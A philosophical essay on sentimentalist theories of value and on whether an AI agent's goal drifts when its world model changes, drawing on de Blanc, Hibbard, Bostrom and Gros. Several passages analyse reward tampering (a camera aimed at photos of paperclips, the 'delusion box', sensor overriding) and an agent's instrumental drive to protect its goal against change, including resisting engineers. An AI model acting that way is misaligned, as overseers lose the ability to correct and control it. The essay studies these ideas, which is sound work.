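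Yao also questions whether D'Arms and Jacobson can separate fit from ethics. In one example, Ben is ashamed that his parents were poor immigrants, and Beth tells him that he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson count this as the wrong kind of reason, because it doesn't show that his shame is inaccurate. But Beth might mean that people should judge themselves only by what they are responsible for, in which case she is talking about what merits shame. Yao suggests elsewhere that D'Arms and Jacobson find the moralistic fallacy so often because they project one conception of morality onto every ethical outlook. This criticism seems strong for shame and anger, since people with different values will describe what these emotions are about differently. It is weaker for fear, whose goal is easier to see from behaviour.

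D'Arms and Jacobson themselves don't think the theory extends to moral wrongness. They suppose that Agamemnon was morally right to sacrifice his daughter for the sake of his fleet, and argue that guilt would still be fitting because he betrayed her. On their view, an act can therefore merit guilt without being wrong. Olson replies that the betrayal could be wrong in one respect even if the act was right overall, and that guilt would be fitting in just that respect. If so, a sentimentalist could still explain wrongness in terms of guilt.

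When a feeling persists against someone's judgment, the judgment may be the one in error. In *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, Kauppinen describes walking past a beggar in the rain. He believes that giving money to beggars does them no good, but when this one asks politely, it still seems to him that he ought to give, and he feels a pull to do it. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to report Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but it doesn't seem right to him, and he lies to protect Jim. Huck's feeling persists despite a bad belief, much as a phobia persists despite a good one, so we can learn little about whether a feeling is fitting from the fact that it persists.

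### Could "cruel" survive as "heat" did?

Some sentimentalists think that feelings help people identify a value without determining what it is. Gert compares this to the way people use the sensation of heat to detect a property whose nature they can then discover. The comparison comes from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980), in which "heat" refers to the property that causes a certain sensation in us, and that property turns out to be the motion of molecules. Causing the sensation is only an accidental feature of heat, so a fire would still be hot if nobody were there to feel it.

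This explains why people who believed in caloric could drop their false theory of heat and keep the word. They used "heat" for whatever caused the sensation, so it had referred to molecular motion all along. If "heat" had meant "caloric", they would have had to conclude that nothing was ever hot. Kauppinen (2017), in *Empathy as the Moral Sense?*, adds that later speakers inherit the reference and needn't know how anyone fixed it. So even people who had lost the sensation could go on talking about heat.

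"Cruel" might survive in this way. Suppose a boy burns a cat for fun, and his neighbours, who believe that pain is a disturbance of a fluid in the nerves, are horrified and call it cruel. When physiologists find no such fluid, the neighbours can keep the word, because they were horrified that the boy enjoyed hurting the cat. Kripke thought that something might cause the sensation of heat without being heat, but that nothing could feel like pain without being pain. So the neighbours could discover that the cat felt nothing, but not that what felt like pain to the cat was really something else.

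"Shameful" is a harder case because people have felt shame about cowardice, poverty, illness, nakedness and their parents' accents, which may have nothing else in common. If so, the word does not refer to a shared property the way "heat" refers to molecular motion, and people would have to abandon it or decide which cases of shame are merited.

The main weakness of the analogy with heat is that nobody has to decide whether a fire *merits* the sensation. Kauppinen points out that if moral words referred to whatever caused certain feelings in the people who first used them, "slavery is wrong" might be false just because those people sympathised more with slave owners than with slaves. It would also be hard to explain why moral judgments tend to motivate us now.

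Michael Slote tries to avoid this result by making the feeling part of the meaning of "morally good". He thinks anyone who understands the term knows that it refers to whatever causes warm feelings towards people through empathy, and that only warm, caring motives can do this. Kauppinen replies with the example of a shopkeeper who is honest purely from duty and feels no warmth towards his customers. Someone could obviously approve of him morally, but Slote's theory implies that no one could. The example counts against Slote's choice of feeling, and a theory that used a different feeling might do better.

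*The Evolutionary Debunker* defends another option, "Sentimental Realism", on which facts about value are fully objective but we pick them out with concepts that are essentially tied to emotions. Values would then be as stable as heat, and we could still ask whether a particular emotion was correct. But a sentimental realist also has to say what the objective facts are. For cruelty, they might be facts about pain and the motives of people who inflict it, but it is much less clear what they could be for shame.

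### Is fittingness a judgment of reason?

If the shameful is what makes shame fitting, and shame is fitting when its object is shameful, the definition seems circular. McDowell and Wiggins accept this, because they aren't trying to reduce values to anything else. They think it is still informative to learn that the shameful, unlike mass and shape, is essentially connected to a human response. They may be right, but the definition doesn't help Ben decide whether his shame is fitting.

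A more serious objection from rationalists is that deciding whether a feeling is fitting looks like reasoning, since it involves comparing the case with a standard and weighing evidence. Philosophers who aren't sentimentalists have also explained value in terms of fitting attitudes. A. C. Ewing thought that we know what is fitting by intellectual intuition, and T. M. Scanlon thought that it depends on what people could reasonably accept. So a rationalist could accept the whole analysis and say that reason, not feeling, determines what has value.

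Gibbard can reply that judging a feeling fitting means accepting a norm, and that accepting a norm is a motivational state rather than a discovery. Adam Smith, Hume's friend and fellow sentimentalist, thought the only precise measure of fittingness was the sympathy of an impartial and well-informed spectator, but this brings back the question of why anyone should care what the spectator feels. D'Arms and Jacobson say that each emotion supplies its own standard. *The alchemists* (2025) doubts that they can base values on facts about human sentiments and also treat those values as fundamental. Olson also complains that they leave the nature of fittingness unclear.

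Other philosophers give up part of the sentimentalist view. Christine Tappolet thinks an emotion is correct when its object really has the value in question, so values explain which emotions are correct, not the other way round. Pál-Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, argues that whether an emotion is fitting depends on the agent's own values and commitments. But then what merits anger or shame could change whenever the agent's values do, which is close to the problem Prinz faced.

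The rationalist objection shows that judging fittingness involves reasoning. Sentimentalists can accept that, as long as the standard itself comes from feeling. This is plausible for amusement. Someone who had never been amused could learn from other people that a joke was funny, much as a colour-blind person can learn that a light is red. But if nobody had ever been amused, probably no joke would be funny.

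Fear is different, because a falling rock can kill people whether or not anyone is afraid of it. In *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, Berker (2025) challenges D'Arms and Jacobson's claim that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without referring to human responses. The challenge seems likely to succeed for fear, and if it does, an agent that had never felt fear could work out what merits it. The same may be true of cruelty, if the agent could find out what victims of cruelty feel.

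## How can learning about the world change a goal?

An agent that uses reasoning to work out what is dangerous or cruel has to state its conclusions in the terms of its world model, and it may later find that those terms don't apply to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, since "ontology" is another word for a world model. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the agent can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy its goal.

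De Blanc proposes that programmers write an agent's goal in terms of a world model they understand. A general procedure would then translate the goal into any model the agent adopts later. This is a kind of reinterpretation, which means giving a goal new content because its old terms no longer match the agent's world model.

### Translating a goal into a new model

In de Blanc's paper, a goal is a utility function, U, which assigns each state in the agent's old model a number for how desirable it is. To apply U to the new model, he constructs a map, φ (phi), from the new states to the old ones. The translated goal is U∘φ, or "U after φ". The agent uses φ to find a new state's counterpart in the old model, then looks up the value there. Some new states have no single counterpart, so φ gives probabilities for several old states. If a new state is equally likely to correspond to an old state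 worth 1 or one worth 0, its value is 0.5.

Each model describes how the agent's actions change the state of the world and what its sensor readings will be in each state. De Blanc looks for φ and a second map, from old states to new ones, that let each model predict the other as accurately as possible. Suppose the agent wants to predict the result of moving left. It could use the new model directly, or it could translate its present state into the old model, predict the move there, and translate the result back. With good maps the two predictions should be close. De Blanc makes this comparison for every state and action, in both directions, and also compares the models' predictions about the sensors. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error. He measures error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution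 approximates another.

The search doesn't use the names of the states. It also doesn't use U, so what the agent wants doesn't affect how the procedure translates its goal.

### The corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

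De Blanc ran his search ten times from random starting points. The best φ it found gives these probabilities that each new square corresponds to each old one:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fifth new square corresponds to the old right end, so the translated goal assigns it a value of 1 and every other square 0. The agent should walk to the end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

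De Blanc tried no other goal, so the calculations below are not in his paper, though they use only his numbers. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. U would then be 1 for the second old square and 0 for the rest, which translates to the values in the second row of the table: 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0. The agent would still go to the second square if it could, but it would now value the middle square about half as much.

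The middle square gets this value because the old goal was ambiguous in a way nobody could have noticed. In the four-square corridor, the second square was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the five-square corridor, these are different squares. If the engineers had chosen the second square because there was a charging point two steps from the right end, the agent would now wait in the wrong place.

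Learning about the world can also change how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another without changing the order of its preferences. If the old squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones are worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The agent still prefers each square to the one on its left, but the two middle steps are worth only half as much as the steps at the ends. This would matter if the agent had to gamble on which square it ended up on.

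The ends translate cleanly because, in both models, the sensor gives a distinct reading at each of them. It gives the same reading on all the inner squares, so the agent can distinguish those only by counting moves to an end, and that count differs between the models. If an agent's state is translated into the other model and back, an agent that starts on the middle square has only a 28% chance of returning to it and is more likely to land on either neighbour. De Blanc says that this round trip nearly recovers the original state, which overstates the result for the middle square.

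So observation helps determine what a goal is about. It also makes de Blanc's own test easy, because "stand at the right end" and "get the right-end reading" describe the same situations. Most goals that engineers care about have no sensor reading that matches them this closely.

De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the search would take far too long for large ones. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it was too early to propose any specific algorithm, because changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first complaint seems a little harsh, since the corridor example makes one of those problems much easier to see. The second commenter could have gone further,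 because even if the divergence is a good measure for prediction, de Blanc gives no reason to think that the map that predicts best also best preserves what mattered about the goal.

He suggests that before switching the agent on, programmers could translate its goal into every model of the world it might adopt. This procedure, which doesn't involve feeling, would give the agent a standard for reinterpreting its goal from the start. Following that standard wouldn't be drift, even if the engineers disliked the result.

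### Could the goal be about observations?

De Blanc mentions that an agent can avoid this problem if its goal refers only to its percepts, which are what it receives through its sensors, including any reward signal. The agent may completely change its beliefs about what causes its percepts, but the set of possible percepts stays the same, so the goal never needs translating. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, has a goal of this kind. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and acts to maximize the reward it expects to receive.

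De Blanc rejects this solution because engineers want an agent to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent might learn to manipulate the signal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, describes a machine that gets a reward whenever its camera shows a big pile of paperclips and learns to point the camera at photographs of paperclips. He thinks several signals of different kinds would be harder to manipulate, and that evolution did something similar by rewarding us for eating and mating, among other things.

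Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace what it observes with whatever it likes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out their argument. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1, and that an agent is 90% sure that such a box exists. Inside the box it can always get a reward of 1, so choosing the box is worth at least 0.9. If the agent can expect only 0.6 without using the box in a world where it exists, then refusing it is worth at most 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. The agent therefore takes the box and stops trying to affect anything outside it, even though its goal has stayed the same.

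Hibbard instead proposes defining the goal in terms of the model of the environment that the agent learns. For example, he cares about his dogs and, when they are out of sight, judges from his mental model that they are resting happily in the kitchen. He would avoid delusions that made this model inaccurate because he cares about the dogs themselves.

He gives an example in which an agent scores a point whenever its last action matched a hidden switch. The switch may change at random every fourth step. An agent that watches the switch can predict it on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it scores 0.875 on average. The agent can also override its sensor and choose what it observes, but then it loses track of the switch and scores 0.5, so it has a good reason to keep watching. If its goal were to match what it *observed*, it could score a point every time by overriding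 the sensor.

Hibbard admits he has examples but no general proof. His solution also brings back de Blanc's problem. The designers don't know what model the agent will learn, so they have to describe what they care about and hope that something in the model fits the description. Hibbard acknowledges that nothing may fit. He thinks designers can make good enough assumptions about the physical world. That seems fair for dogs, but engineers in 1842 could have thought the same about vital force, which turned out not to exist.

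Even a goal about percepts may need some interpretation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI so that it can value whole histories of actions and percepts, instead of only adding up rewards. Some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions at some point. The agent could take this to mean that it might die then, or only that the hypothesis doesn't predict what comes next. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has a one in two chance of ending everything. Later rewards count for less. If the agent treats missing predictions as death, always acting safely is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it instead assumes that it will carry on, always taking the risk is worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing predictions tend to coincide with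 a real chance of death.

### What counts as a paperclip?

Petersen's paper replies to Bostrom, who worries that a superintelligent machine with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible might turn everything into paperclips, including us. Petersen points out that this goal does not specify what counts as a paperclip. Do staples, C-clamps or simulated paperclips count? Does a paperclip count if it is 20 nanometres long, or if it would snap as soon as anyone used it? Does an ordinary paperclip still count if nobody could ever use it, because the machine has already turned all the paper and people into paperclips?

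The most important question is whether a paperclip has to have some chance of being useful. If it does, the machine has a reason to leave paper and people alone, since paperclips are useless without them. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make more things like that wouldn't help much, because the instruction doesn't specify which similarities matter. The machine could copy the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

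Petersen concludes that a machine would have to learn what a goal this complex requires, and he thinks it would do this by looking for coherence among its goals and beliefs. He allows one exception, in which engineers specify a paperclip precisely, as an object of a certain alloy, shape and size, within certain tolerances. The machine might then have nothing left to interpret, and Petersen says we would be in serious trouble.

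Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks that even this goal could change in meaning. Technical terms are defined using other technical terms. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second, which have definitions of their own. These definitions rest on scientific theories, and if the theories turn out to be wrong or confused, an agent will have to reinterpret the goal or give it up as meaningless. Totschnig asks what we would do with an old instruction that mentioned phlogiston or vital force. We could read it as its writers understood it, but then nobody could carry it out. Or we could work out what they would have wanted if they had known what we know. He compares this to the long debate about how to interpret a constitution.

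Totschnig seems right that no definition is guaranteed to survive every discovery. He goes on to argue that nobody can predict how a superhuman AI would understand its instructions, and that for practical purposes it would therefore be choosing its own goal. This is much less certain, and it depends on how far its new theories would depart from ours. When physicists redefined the metre in terms of the speed of light, they chose a figure that agreed with the old metre as closely as they could measure. A factory making paperclips would not have noticed. An overturned theory often leaves the medium-sized objects it described almost exactly where they were, so a goal about such objects may need a new definition without needing new behaviour. (Totschnig also argues that an agent's learning could lead it to reject a goal as invalid, which is a separate matter from what the goal means.)

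### Which concepts survive a change of theory?

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when a concept in one model must also be available in another. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable things but explain them with different hidden variables. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine emphasized, models can agree in all their predictions and still have radically different internal structures.

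When a gas has settled to an even temperature, someone could work out that temperature from either of two distant portions alone. Once they know it, they learn nothing more about one portion by studying the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that any other model that makes the same predictions about the two portions, and fully explains the connection between them, must contain enough information to determine the temperature. This is because the variables that explain the connection must capture whatever the portions have in common, including the temperature. The result still holds approximately if a variable only roughly meets the conditions. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no other kind of hidden variable that explains the connection has this guarantee.

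The theorem implies that de Blanc's agent with the thermostat's goal should be able to find temperature in its quantum model, even if it can't find atoms there, as long as that model predicts and explains the gas as well as the classical one did. The theorem doesn't apply to the agent in the corridor, because its two models make different predictions. Getting from the left end to the right end takes three moves in one model and four in the other.

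Vital force is harder to classify. Suppose the guardian's engineers could tell whether something had vital force by checking either its metabolism or whether it maintained itself. As long as the two tests agreed, vital force might have behaved like a natural latent, and a later theory would contain an equivalent concept under a different name. But a machine that repairs itself without a metabolism passes the second test and fails the first. Once there are many such machines, a later theory is no longer guaranteed to contain an equivalent concept, and the guardian has to decide whether it cares about metabolism or self-maintenance.

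### What if the agent never changes its ontology?

De Blanc's agent has trouble because it replaces one model with another. An engineer could avoid this by defining both the agent's beliefs and its utility function U over a single set of possible worlds, fixed at the start. Learning would then change only how likely the agent thought each world was. The agent could become very confused, but it would never abandon its ontology, so U would always apply.

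The LessWrong wiki's article *ontology identification* gives an example of the problems this could cause. In its example, engineers who know only the physics of 1900 want an agent to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. They give the agent unlimited computing power, but it can conceive only of worlds made of classical atoms, which have no parts. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms are made of smaller things. The simplest explanation it can form is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera.

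The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. It won't care about the carbon around it, because it doesn't count that as carbon. According to the article, the agent behaves exactly as if it believed in quantum physics but cared only about worlds with fundamental carbon atoms. Its goal has kept its content and force, but the agent is useless to the people who wanted diamonds. A guardian built this way would never learn that there is no vital force. It would explain the chemists' results with a contrived story in which vital force still existed, and what it protected would depend on that story.

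Most people would want the agent to conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and to go on making diamonds. But it would still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so the agent had no reason to ask about it before it knew about neutrons. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. If the agent wanted diamonds for cutting glass, it could test whether carbon-14 diamonds worked, but if it wanted them for their own sake, no experiment could settle whether they counted.

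## If sentimentalism is right, does a goal without feeling drift?

Someone who has always wanted diamonds for their own sake might decide whether carbon-14 diamonds count by noticing how they feel about them. An agent that feels nothing can't do this, so a sentimentalist might expect its goal to drift when its world model changes. But a sentimentalist could also think the goal is unusually safe from drift, because learning about the world doesn't give anyone a reason to change what they ultimately want.

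### The argument for stability

The case for stability combines Hume's separation of ends from beliefs with a point about means:

1. Learning gives an agent a reason to change a final goal only if the goal could turn out to be false.
2. A final goal can't be false, because it is something the agent tries to make the world fit.
3. So learning gives the agent no reason to change its final goal.
4. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, which gives it an instrumental reason to protect the goal.
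5. So an agent that is good at choosing means will tend to keep its final goal, however much it learns.

None of these steps refers to feeling, so the argument applies to a goal that is purely cognitive in the weak sense. It doesn't apply to a goal made up only of beliefs, since beliefs can be false. Hume would also have qualified step 3, because he thought a passion ends when the person discovers it rested on a false belief.

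Bostrom similarly draws on Hume to support the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. If Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate, Bostrom can reject the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would form certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, that would necessarily change what it wanted. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls the thesis a narrower analogue of Hume's view about reason and morality. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

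Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he gives three ways in which it could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves:

- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motive its beliefs produced. A machine that came to believe that counting sand was pointless might feel some pull from that belief and still go on counting.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. The machine could learn everything about the physics of sand without forming any opinion about what is worth doing.
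- Engineers might be able to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly works as beliefs and desires do in us. If they could direct it at any goal they liked, the thesis would be true whether or not human beliefs can motivate.

None of this guarantees that a strange goal would last. A desire that outweighs everything else today might weaken as the agent becomes more intelligent, just as a drug user's craving might disappear after a large change to their brain. So the argument for stability also depends on step 4.

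### Does an agent have a reason to protect its goal?

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to protect its goal from change. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that nobody would have to program this tendency, because it follows from pursuing a goal rationally. Bostrom makes the same argument under the name "goal-content integrity", but restricts it to final goals, since an agent will often want to change its subgoals when it learns something new.

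Omohundro called tendencies such as goal preservation "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. An agent could likewise protect its goal for instrumental reasons, without feeling any attachment to it.

Hibbard proved a version of this claim for an agent that rates every possible change to itself by its current utility function and makes a change only if the rating strictly improves. He showed that such an agent never chooses to change its utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised Omohundro's argument and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if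 and only if the agent anticipates the effects of the modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

The second condition matters because an agent that judged each day by that day's goal would have a reason to give itself the easiest goal it could. Suppose Bostrom's sand-counting AI is on course to count a million grains tomorrow, but could rewrite its goal tonight to counting just one. Counting one grain would fully achieve the new goal, but it would fail badly by the current goal because 999,999 grains would go uncounted.

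Other philosophers deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it *has*. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, but by then she no longer wants the wall to be blue. A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and pressing the button is necessary to get one.

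The critic seems right about Marian, whose goal on the first day was about how the wall would end up. But someone might intend to pursue a goal only for as long as they have it, and the critic's reply doesn't apply to a goal of that kind. Southan thinks such "shallow" goals are possible in principle, especially for agents that don't feel pleasure or pain. If so, the argument for stability needs a premise about what sort of goal the agent has.

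Southan also describes a reason for keeping a goal that depends on well-being, so an unfeeling agent might lack that reason. If having consistent values makes a woman's life go better and she gives them up, she has made a mistake about her own good, even if she hasn't been instrumentally irrational. An AI without well-being can't make this mistake. But a person whose goal makes them miserable has a reason to drop it, and the AI would lack that reason too.

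Bostrom lists cases in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it. It might want to become an agent that is moved by compassion. It might also delete part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. For example, a guardian that expected to meet only dogs might delete its instructions about yeast. The agent's existing goals support each of these changes, so they aren't drift.

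Bostrom adds in a footnote that an agent whose world model changes might also change how it represents its goal, so as to keep the same goal. This assumes that the agent can tell which new representation preserves the old goal. The case for drift begins with doubts about that assumption.

### The argument for drift

1. When a new world model lacks the terms that stated an old goal, the agent can replace the goal with any of several successors.
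2. Evidence and logic don't choose among these successors.
3. In people, sentiment chooses.
4. An agent without sentiment has nothing that chooses.
5. So if such an agent adopts a successor, neither its old goal nor any standard it accepts supports the change, and its goal has drifted.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several authors defend parts of it, but none of them seems to put the parts together.

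The physicist Claudius Gros comes closest. In *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (2009), he asks how an advanced intelligence selects its own targets. He answers that "rational selection of a primary target is impossible" and that reasoning only helps an agent pursue targets that its emotions have set, a view very close to Hume's.

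*Emotional control* (Gros, 2011) gives the example of playing chess with your child. You might try to win, or to lose without making it obvious. The rules are the same either way, and Gros thinks your emotions determine which you aim for. An agent might instead calculate what to do from one long-term utility function. Gros doubts that anyone could formulate such a function for a general intelligence, or that the agent could use it in real time, since knowledge, time and computing power will always be scarce.

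Scarcity is a good reason for an agent to use shortcuts, but it doesn't follow that the shortcuts have to be emotions. Gros's main evidence that they do is that humans and other animals work this way. He is also discussing which of several goals to pursue next, and an agent could schedule its goals perfectly without knowing whether its goal of protecting vital force now covers yeast. So he supports step 2 only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, though, because in both cases the agent can know all the relevant facts and still have to choose.

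More importantly, Gros argues that an advanced AI needs functional emotions, which are internal states that affect behaviour as emotions would, whether or not anything feels them. In 2011 he explicitly set aside the question of how emotions come to be felt. Gros (2021), in *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences*, argues that a human-level AI would need states that serve the same functions as human emotions, but says that these needn't feel like ours.

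The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attacks the orthogonality thesis more directly. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape our objectives. She is criticising Bostrom's paperclip maker and a similar example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a machine restores the climate by getting rid of people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related objection that evolved intelligence is inherently "value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

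Both works support step 3, since they suggest that people don't choose their goals by reasoning alone, but they give less support to step 4. Human intelligence might depend on emotion because of how human brains evolved, and engineers might build a machine differently. Mitchell concludes only that it is "not at all clear" that intelligence and emotion can be separated. If they can't be, the argument for drift has a different problem, because every highly intelligent agent would have emotions and the argument would apply to none of them.

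### What else could choose?

An agent could choose a successor using a desire it doesn't feel. If the guardian of vital force also wants to prevent injuries, and this desire is just a disposition to act in certain ways, it can prefer whichever successor prevents more of them. An agent could also choose by a fixed rule, such as de Blanc's procedure for translating a goal into a new model. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that an agent with a goal must be able to rank what it perceives as better or worse for that goal, but doesn't need a living body to do so. Every intelligent agent its authors could point to was a living organism, but they deny that this shows intelligence requires life. One could likewise reply that even if every known agent with stable goals has feelings, this doesn't show that stable goals require feeling.

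Gros himself designed a system that chooses without feeling. It plays games such as chess and Go and then classifies each finished game as satisfying, challenging or boring. For example, it might call a game boring if its estimated chance of winning stayed above 70% throughout. The system also has a "character", which is the mix of these experiences it aims for. Suppose its character is 50% satisfying, 30% challenging and 20% boring, and it has learned the following:

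| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Chess | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Half of each | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The system should split its time equally between the two games, since that mix matches its character exactly. If no mix did, it would choose the one with the smallest error. The numbers are only an illustration. Engineers could add a chat room to its options without changing the method, because the criteria don't depend on what the activity is.

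A guardian with this kind of character might find yeast boring and dogs challenging, and adopt whichever successor gave it the right mix. Step 4 is therefore false as it stands, because something in an unfeeling agent could easily determine its choice. But the guardian's choice would have nothing to do with why anyone wanted to protect vital force. The change would still be drift unless the guardian already accepted its character as a standard for what its goals should be. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that an agent without sentiment has no *standard* for choosing.

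*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) gives a reason to doubt step 2. It proposes that agents represent the world in ways that separate what matters to their goals from what doesn't, so that goals and representations depend on each other. A guardian that had spent years looking after living things would probably have concepts such as injury, infection and starvation, whatever it believed about vital force. Its new model might then favour one successor from the start. This is plausible for an agent that learns from its own work, but less so for one that gets its new biology from a textbook written for other purposes. A guardian that had only worked in a kennel would also have little reason to develop concepts that separate metabolism from sentience.

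### Would feeling keep the goal steady?

Even if only sentiment could choose a successor, the choice might not last. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of attempts to give AI systems emotions, describes a model called EMA, which simulates emotions that change as an agent checks its progress against its expectations and watches for threats. These emotions affect whether the agent keeps a goal, adjusts it or gives it up. A guardian built like this could lose interest in protecting anything after a week of setbacks. It might decide that only sentience matters after seeing an injured dog, then change its mind while walking through an old forest.

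The Human Iterations blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) goes further and suggests that people get through changes of world view *because* their values are loose. The same person reacts to the news differently just after waking than in the evening. People also imagine how others would react, and adopt some of those reactions. Over time, some of these responses work out better than others, and the person merges them into a new outlook. The post concludes that if this is the only way to survive such a crisis, any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to value drift. A machine too rigid to give up on paperclips then could not make the discoveries that would make it dangerous.

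If this is right, sentimentalists have the relation between feeling and stability backwards. Empathy helps people cope with a new world view by letting their values change, and an agent without it would get stuck. But the post gives little evidence for this, and its conclusion holds only if there is no other way to cope. De Blanc's procedure is another way, at least for very simple agents.

Gros thinks that people can control their emotions only because they are aware of them. A "zombie", in his sense, has emotional drives that it can't notice, so when it is hungry it just goes for the food. This suggests that feeling might help people endorse or resist their goals rather than tell them what their goals mean. But a program might be able to get the same control without feeling anything, by reading the numbers that encode its drives. Gros also expects that the more intelligent an AI is, the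 harder it will be to keep its motivations, choice of goals and reflection in a stable balance, so he doesn't think that adding emotions would make its goals safe.

### Is there a goal to drift?

A stricter sentimentalist might say that without sentiment there is no goal at all. On this view, the guardian never wanted to protect anything, so if its behaviour changes when it learns biology, no goal has drifted.

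Mitchell gives some reason to take this seriously. She quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers who label part of a program "GOAL" and then assume it works like one. He advised renaming a similar label something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. Mitchell applies the point to the head of DeepMind, who said the goal of its Go-playing program AlphaGo was to beat the best human players.

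The warning is fair, but an unfeeling program could pass McDermott's test. Armstrong says informally that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it makes ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is one of its goals. The guardian passes easily if it keeps finding new ways to protect the same creatures whenever someone blocks the old ones.

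Strict sentimentalists can still refuse to call this a goal, but that would change little. Bostrom's third possibility is an alien system without desires, which he suggests calling an "optimization process". Such a system could transform the world as thoroughly as an agent with desires. Someone who lives near the guardian will want to know whether it will still protect the same creatures next year, whatever they call the state that guides it.

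### How both arguments can be right

The argument for stability is mainly about how strongly a goal motivates an agent, while the argument for drift is about the goal's content. An agent could be as determined as ever to keep its goal but be unable to tell which of several new goals would count as keeping it.

The guardian is in this position when it learns that there is no vital force. It hasn't learned that protecting living things was a mistake, and while it still believed in vital force, it had good reason to resist an engineer who wanted it to collect stamps instead. But it can't use its old goal to choose between metabolism, self-maintenance and sentience. If all it wants is to protect things that have vital force, no plan protects more of them than any other, because none exist.

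The guardian's next step depends on how it handles ties. Hibbard's agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, and no successor is an improvement by the old goal. A guardian built this way would keep its empty goal and do nothing. If it still gave vital force a one-in-a-million chance of existing, it would act as if the force existed, since its plans would differ in value only in that case. Its goal does not drift in either case.

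The guardian's goal drifts only if the guardian adopts a successor goal without support from anything it already accepts. The argument needs the extra premise that this will happen, and a lack of feeling doesn't establish it. The guardian might have an unfelt desire to prevent suffering, or a rule to work out what the engineers were trying to protect. Sentimentalists who count unfelt desires as sentiments can agree that either of these might support a successor goal. Those who count only felt emotions have to show that an unfelt desire or rule can't be a standard, which neither Gros nor Mitchell tries to do.

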